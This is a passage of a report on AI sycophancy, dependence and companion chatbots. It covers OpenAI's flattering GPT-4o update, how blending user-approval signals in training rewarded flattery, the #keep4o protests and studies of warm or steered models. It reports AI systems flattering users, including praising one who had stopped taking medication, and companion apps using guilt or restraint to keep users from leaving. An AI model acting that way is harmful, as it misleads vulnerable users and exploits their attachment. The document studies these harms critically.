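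The measure of reliance also misses people like her. It depends on users revealing that they can't cope without AI, and people whose chatbot is always available have little chance to find that out, let alone tell the chatbot. Most of the 1 in 2,500 conversations rated severe involve people in visible distress. Someone who is contentedly dependent would usually be rated "none". And because Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a harm, even a perfect version of their study would leave out much ordinary deskilling.

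Other effects may appear only after a conversation ends. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgments. Their judgments shifted, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Discussions with an ordinary chatbot had no such effect, yet participants found the two equally likeable and convincing. Neither a transcript nor a rating would have revealed the later change. The experiment was small and the chatbot was instructed to persuade, so the results do not show that Claude has this effect in normal use.

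Measuring lost skills would require contact with users outside the chat. Anthropic could ask volunteers for permission to keep their records for several years, and independent researchers could give them a short task each year to do without AI, such as writing a difficult letter or finding a fault in a program. Anthropic would have to keep personal conversations for much longer than it does now, which would reduce the volunteers' privacy. The study would also need a comparison group of people who seldom use AI, since skills can fade for other reasons.

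## ChatGPT's flattering update and the measures used to train it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

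Some of the replies were silly, but others were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

### How OpenAI combined its reward signals

OpenAI described its training process a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains a base model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff decide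 how much each signal counts.

The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, as Anthropic later found in user ratings of disempowering chats. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

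One user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose that during training the model writes two answers, a candid one explaining that few customers would want soggy cereal and a flattering one calling the idea bold. OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights, so the numbers in this example are invented.

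| | Primary signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total at 30% | Total at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.72** | **0.68** | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.62 | **0.66** |

Each total is a weighted average. When approval counts for 20%, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The two answers tie when approval counts for 37.5%. Training makes flattery more common above that weight and rarer below it, even though the answers and people's opinions of them stay the same.

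The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. If two changes each add ten percentage points to the weight of approval, the candid answer still wins when either one raises it from 20% to 30%, but the flattering answer wins when both raise it to 40%. The real update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model flatter users.

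### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checks safety, and has experienced staff talk to the model. It also runs A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the product.

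The update did well in the A/B tests. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more approval from users, and the tests measured approval, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to earn it through flattery. A separate test for sycophancy might have revealed this, but OpenAI had none in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its written rules prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

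OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. The Times reported a more specific warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the new version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and the Times relied partly on anonymous employees, but in both accounts people who had talked to the model at length noticed a problem that did not show up in the metrics.

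OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B tests had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

Complaints began as soon as everyone had the new version. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Fortune, guessed that the update was like New Coke, which beat the original recipe in taste tests in the 1980s and then set off a customer revolt. People may enjoy one flattering answer but tire of flattery in every conversation. It is also possible that most users never minded. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the "most vocal users" hated the update, and vocal users may be unusually quick to spot flattery. If so, a less blatant version might have passed the same tests and drawn few complaints.

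The release had begun on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to reverse it. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to the Times the restored version was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding, so users got a version that was still sycophantic, though less so. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

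### Return rates as a measure of success

The Times, citing four employees, also reported that HH's users were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced detailed usage tracking in 2023, when some colleagues saw no reason to care how often people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

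Return rates helped OpenAI choose between finished versions of the model. Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes them as a reward signal in training, but using them this way can have a similar effect to training on them. If the company keeps choosing the version that brings more people back, ChatGPT will gradually acquire the traits that do so, including flattery if it works.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI had taken the same position in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), where it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

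Return rates are a better target than time spent, which would reward a chatbot for giving long-winded answers. But, like conversation records, they cannot distinguish reliance from dependence, and they can make a success look like a failure. If the owner of the letting agency asks ChatGPT to teach her to write good letters and it succeeds, she may need it only twice a year, and would then appear as a lost user in the daily and weekly return figures.

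Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and colleagues had debated the question in 2020, when the companion app Replika was running on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more.

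In October 2025, about two months after OpenAI's statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could have met that goal by attracting newcomers or making ChatGPT more useful, without making anyone more dependent. But the message suggests its managers believed they were losing users because the chatbot had become less validating.

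### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released the less validating model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. It made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users the same day. During the launch demonstration, presenters had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. In late September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models mid-conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had picked. This started another round of complaints.

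OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be 800,000 people if OpenAI was counting against the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported in late 2025. The percentage also appears to include free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

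### What the protesters wanted back

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) of Syracuse University studied 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts showed signs of emotional attachment, about 13% showed signs of dependence on the model for work, and about 6% showed both. One user, who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others had given the model a name, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

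Many of the protesters also objected to having no say. Of the posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of lost choice. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. However, only 31 posts used strongly coercive terms, and calling a change "forced" is already close to talking about rights.

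*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period that includes the final retirement. Yiwen Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them by subject and by the reasons people gave. About 23,000 posts contained an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings.

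| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

Only 2% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about finding an alternative. This could mean that people felt unable to replace GPT-4o, or that those who had happily moved to Claude or Gemini had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

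Neither study can show how common such attachment was. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who campaign for a model are probably more attached to it than most users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the Times reported. That estimate came from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, so it would miss attached users who never wrote anything that revealed it.

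### The cost of withdrawing a model

Customers who dislike a change in a product can usually buy from a competitor, but Lai found that this was little help to people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. They could not take the model with them because it ran on OpenAI's computers, and another company's chatbot would have been a different companion. Their only option was to persuade OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available.

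Keeping GPT-4o available also had a drawback, because OpenAI had said that GPT-5 improved on it partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". When the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers, the people most likely to miss it could use it again, provided they paid. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) includes one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. A developer may then struggle to correct a harmful design even after recognising the problem.

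This complicates Davidson's argument that people will notice growing dependence on AI and correct it. Users noticed the flattery in April and forced OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. In August they noticed another change, but many wanted the more validating model back. Some had good practical reasons to prefer GPT-4o for their work and were not asking for flattery. Still, OpenAI had made a change partly to reduce emotional reliance, and the users who noticed it most pushed the company to undo it.

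Lai suggests that companies could soften such losses with archives, continued access to old models for users who want it, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI gave no real notice in August 2025 but about two weeks' notice in 2026. Posts under the hashtag still peaked around the February retirement, but this does not mean the notice was useless, because by then the protesters were organised and the removal was final.

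OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with newer models that it had adjusted in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users, and it offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It retired one of those models, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user who becomes attached to a particular model may therefore go through the same loss repeatedly.

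### What OpenAI has changed since

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In July 2025, the technologists at Georgetown noted that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for outsiders to verify them. In August, OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card, which covers the model's safety and testing, that it had made significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy".

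The August statement included two measures aimed at how people use the product. ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions. OpenAI also said that when users ask personal questions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should stop giving verdicts and instead help them think through the decision by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. Herdağdelen and colleagues proposed a similar approach for agents that advise analysts.

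On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, as it explained in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In tests on conversations about emotional dependence, the new model followed OpenAI's policy in 97% of its replies, up from 50% for the August version of GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. So the August model, which protesters had found cold, still broke the policy in half of its replies in these tests.

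OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the percentages do not describe ordinary conversations. It also used language models to grade the replies. The test assesses ChatGPT's replies without measuring how its users are doing. For example, if a man talks to ChatGPT every night instead of seeing his friends, each reply could encourage him to call one of them and pass the test even as he becomes more isolated.

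OpenAI has taken the same approach with later models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, states that the company's models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. OpenAI trains them not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult conversations with under-18s about emotional reliance.

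Outside tests of GPT-5 support some of OpenAI's claims. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still responded poorly to users' feelings of being addicted to chatbots.

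### Whether advertising changes the incentive

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 for users on the free and Go plans. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*). By October the ads had reached 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). In early December OpenAI's finance chief said the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The higher figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday and may not last.

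Ads mean OpenAI can now make more money when free users chat more. Advertisers can pay for each view or click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Without ads, each extra message from a free user uses computing power and earns OpenAI nothing unless that person eventually subscribes.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads, expected the company to follow its principles at first, but warned in a New York Times essay that it was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*). She pointed out that OpenAI said it did not optimise for activity solely to earn advertising revenue, yet was reportedly already optimising for daily users (quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*).

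OpenAI says it shows no ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but it does not address the problem with HH, which no advertiser had asked for. OpenAI chose that version because users liked it, and it also brought them back more often.

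The Code Orange memo set its target for daily users about four months before the first ads appeared, so competition alone was enough to make OpenAI want people to return, and advertising gives it another reason. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has affected ChatGPT's behaviour, but OpenAI could make it easier by publishing how much weight it gives return rates when choosing between versions of a model.

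## Companion apps built to keep people talking

OpenAI says it wants people to leave ChatGPT once they have done what they came for. Users of a companion app come for the conversation itself, so there is no obvious point at which the app has done its job. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) puts Character.AI at 28 million active users, Chai at 4 million and Replika at 2.5 million.

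### How the apps earn money and hold attention

Companion apps mostly make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp explain in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). All three bring in more when people keep using the app.

Chai's developer, Chai Research, has published some of the ways it measures user engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) says that companies often try to raise retention, the share of users who chat again a given number of days after their first conversation. Measuring 30-day retention takes 30 days, so the researchers also counted the messages people sent per conversation. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) added the average time spent per visiting user. Both papers are old, and Chai may use other measures now.

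De Freitas argues that companion apps hold people's attention because they combine qualities that seldom occur together. A dog is always pleased to see its owner but cannot discuss a bad day at work, and a friend who can may be asleep, busy or unsympathetic. A companion app answers at any hour, seems to understand and rarely disagrees. It has a name and a character, and it can remember yesterday's conversation and pick it up again. It can also message the user first, which makes it seem to have been thinking of them.

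Simulated feelings may make a companion app harder to leave than an ordinary assistant. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they also want to give comfort when someone seems upset. If a companion claims to be lonely, a user who logs off gives up a source of comfort and may also feel that they are abandoning someone in need.

### What the apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companion apps. In long conversations, the share could exceed half.

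The researchers, who had some funding from Harvard Business School, then tested six popular apps. An AI model played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. The companion used emotional means to keep the user from leaving in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

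The audit does not show whether anyone at these companies intended such replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters, some of which may be possessive because a user wrote them that way. Replika's replies can't be explained this way, because it offers a single companion designed by the company. A model could also have learned clinging farewells from fiction in its training data, without being trained to keep users longer. The result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid these replies whatever causes them.

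De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects of these replies in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an exchange with a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

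| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages after the goodbye | Average seconds after the goodbye | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
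| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. For the quitting experiment, the researchers replaced the neutral farewell with a curter one, "Okay. That's all for now".

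All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell. The paper reports the largest increase in messages as 14 times, although the average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16. The ratio is so high partly because hardly anyone wrote more after a neutral farewell. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, or an extra minute and 20 seconds. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been easier to keep than people with their own reasons to leave.

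### Curiosity, anger and the wish to quit

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, participants rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100 if Jessie told them she had one more thing to say, compared with 51 after a neutral farewell. Both groups rated their enjoyment at about 57. The tactic worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it does not seem to need an established relationship.

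Anger also led people to write more, in some cases just to scold Jessie, but it had no clear effect on how long they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening, even though Jessie had grabbed their arm in the story.

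Guilt had no measurable effect, which does not fit easily with De Freitas's idea that people stay to look after the companion. But these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may feel differently.

Replies that pleaded with people to stay or tried to restrain them from leaving greatly increased their wish to quit the app. The promise of one more thing kept people longest without increasing their wish to quit, although readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that tracked only cancellations would therefore have reason to remove the crudest replies and keep the most effective one. People might lose patience with a companion that promised one more thing every night, but the experiment covered only a single exchange with an app that none of the participants had used.

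### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but attachment usually takes longer to form. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed people for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). All seven researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so they were not testing their own employer's product.

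They made five versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmest shared supposed experiences of its own, joked, and expressed interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers produced the versions with a steering vector instead of written instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers before choosing the next word. From about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies, a training procedure found one list of numbers that made warm replies more likely when the researchers added it at a middle layer. If *a* stands for the model's own numbers at that layer and *v* for the steering vector, the altered model continues from

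*a* + λ*v*

where λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model gets the whole vector, at λ = 0 it behaves normally, and at λ = −1 the researchers subtract the vector, which makes the model colder. The other two versions used half doses. This method also stopped participants from talking a cold version into being friendly. When simulated users asked for a change of manner midway, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while steered models barely moved.

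The vector affected more than friendliness. In separate tests, flattery and agreement rose steeply as its strength increased, so some effects of the warm versions may come from sycophancy.

A sample of 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race, joined the main trial between April and June 2025. Each chatted with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss personal and emotional topics and the other half to discuss UK policy. In a separate random split, half of the participants used a version that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

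In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with warm versions scored 6 points higher on sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress. It grew over the four weeks in every group, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% of participants used unpaid time to say goodbye to it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to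 the month-long or single-session study.

The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. People felt slightly better straight after talking to them, but this advantage shrank. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). Because the personal group did no worse than people who had only one session, Kirk and colleagues suggest that they missed a small benefit rather than being harmed.

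People in the trial noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this did not make them like it more or feel better. Among the versions without memory, the warm ones seemed to remember people better than the cold ones did. Memory might matter more after years of shared history than after a month. The trial also did not test messages that a chatbot sends unprompted, because people chatted at set times.

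### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at half the maximum warmth (λ = 0.5). The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because it claimed feelings and experiences that they did not expect from a machine.

To compare these doses with commercial products, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the replies for warmth. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28, a lower dose than the one that produced the strongest attachment. Newer models may be warmer or less warm than this. OpenAI, for example, has tried to reduce emotional reliance.

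Attachment in this trial peaked with a version that people found pleasant and not especially strange, so excessive warmth is a poor warning sign. Developers who look only at the most effusive chatbots could miss the strongest attachment, and users may not see it coming.

### Wanting without liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish enjoying something, which they call liking, from feeling driven to seek it out, which they call wanting. The two usually go together, but smokers may crave every cigarette long after they stop enjoying most of them.

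Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this separation. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people rated the chatbot, and wanting by how sad people felt at the end of the week's chats. Both rose over the month for 45% of people, and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

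By their estimate, one extra person falls into that last group for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one. The figure is one in 11 when warm versions used for personal conversations are compared with cold ones used for politics. But "dependency" is a strong word for what they measured. Someone belongs to the group even if their liking fell and their sadness rose by only a fraction of a point, and people can be sad that a month-long study is ending yet still manage without the chatbot. The pattern is more useful as evidence about warmth than as a count of dependent people.

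Wanting without liking also affects how a developer should test its products. A company that lets people compare a warm and a cold version once, then keeps the one they prefer, will see the warm version's 11-point advantage but not its decline. A four-week test would show that advantage shrinking to 4 points. If the trend had continued at the same pace, the cold version would have caught up after roughly another two weeks of weekday chats, though people's tastes may well have settled before then.

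A longer test would not help if the company tracked only return rates, since people who want a chatbot more while enjoying it less may still open it every day. The company would also need to ask the same people repeatedly whether they enjoyed the conversations and how the rest of their lives were going. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if it measures satisfaction separately from use.

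### Evidence that companions help

Some experiments have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas reports that in his earlier work, talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. Companions seemed to help because people felt heard. The relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next, which fits the short-lived lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues observed.

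Other trials in his review are less favourable. Texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games, which were more habit-forming.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which De Freitas co-wrote, reports a six-week trial of Flourish in which students who used the app had better well-being than students who did not. The comparison group got no app, so some of the benefit could have come from taking part in something they expected to help. Flourish was also the only app in the audit that never tried to stop people leaving, so the result suggests that a companion app may not need such tactics to be useful.

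The benefit may be greatest for a few people in serious trouble. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) used AI partners for support between therapy sessions. One had found a former therapist's constant advice frustrating and wanted only to be listened to. Neither study can show what would have happened without the chatbot. But an average over 2,000 ordinary adults could hide a large benefit, or serious harm, to a handful of them.

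Companion users also differ in what they get from the relationship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who chatted with AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mostly as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more the AI met their need to feel cared for and connected, but loneliness differed little between the groups. People were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether lonely people sought closer bonds and then became less lonely, or whether the bonds had no effect on loneliness. People who felt close to the AI often used it for practical purposes too, which makes it harder for developers to tell who wants a tool and who wants a friend.

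### Time with other people

A companion app could make someone feel better each evening and still leave them worse off if it replaced time with friends. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app that has since faced lawsuits over young users' deaths. About a year later, 439 of the respondents completed a second survey. Those who used chatbots more intensively, confided in them more or relied on them more for company spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were small. Chatbot use, time with others and well-being were all measured at the same time, in the second survey, so unhappiness or isolation may have led people to the chatbot.

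A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause, though it concerned ChatGPT and not a companion app. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again.

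Some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. If the owner of the letting agency stops asking ChatGPT how to word a notice, she may ring a friend who manages flats across town, and they may talk about more than the notice. AI can therefore reduce people's contact with each other even when it isn't acting as a friend.

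The effect was small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, which may have influenced how they described their social lives. More of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%) also missed the final survey. Still, the result does not contradict the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with going without it, while everyone in Kirk and colleagues' main trial used AI, with either a warm or a cold chatbot.

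### What carries over to general chatbots

Dedicated apps account for a small part of AI companionship. A third of the adults in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Of those, 68% had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and 5% a dedicated companion. In Sahandi and Banks's study, three-quarters of the people named a general-purpose model as their companion.

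The findings on warmth generalize best, because Llama is a general-purpose model and the trial covered the range of warmth found in ordinary chatbots. But Llama 3.1 is much less capable than current models, and a chatbot that gives better advice might do more for people's well-being or make them more attached.

Some evidence also suggests that everyday use changes where people turn for support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to an AI for at least five minutes a day for a month. Even those who could talk about anything came to prefer AI more, and other people less, for discussing personal matters. The researchers measured stated preferences and did not track whom participants later confided in.

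The audit covered only companion apps, so its 37.4% figure can't be applied to general chatbots. Attachment to general chatbots also seems weaker on average. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship. But people who had known Jessie for only five minutes kept talking out of curiosity, so a general chatbot that ended its answers by hinting at something more could probably lengthen conversations too. OpenAI or Google could run an ordinary A/B test to find out whether the effect would be as strong.

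People who already have an AI companion may come to see a general chatbot in a similar way. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a plain chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. Leaving out a persona would therefore not prevent everyone from becoming attached to a general chatbot, and its developer cannot assume that only companion apps need to test for attachment.

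Developers can still make their chatbots less warm by default. Kirk and colleagues are encouraged that people grew to like the more businesslike versions, which means a company can reduce attachment without making its chatbot unpleasant. But the chatbot would make a worse first impression, and a user who tries two chatbots for ten minutes each may not use the less warm one long enough to grow to like it. Letting users set the warmth, as OpenAI does, partly avoids this problem, but most people will probably keep the default.

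## Character.AI in court, and the laws on companion chatbots

Much of the pressure to change companion apps has come from parents who sued and from legislatures. Many of the early lawsuits and laws responded to teenagers' deaths, and the best-known court ruling concerns Character.AI.

### From Google to the bankruptcy court

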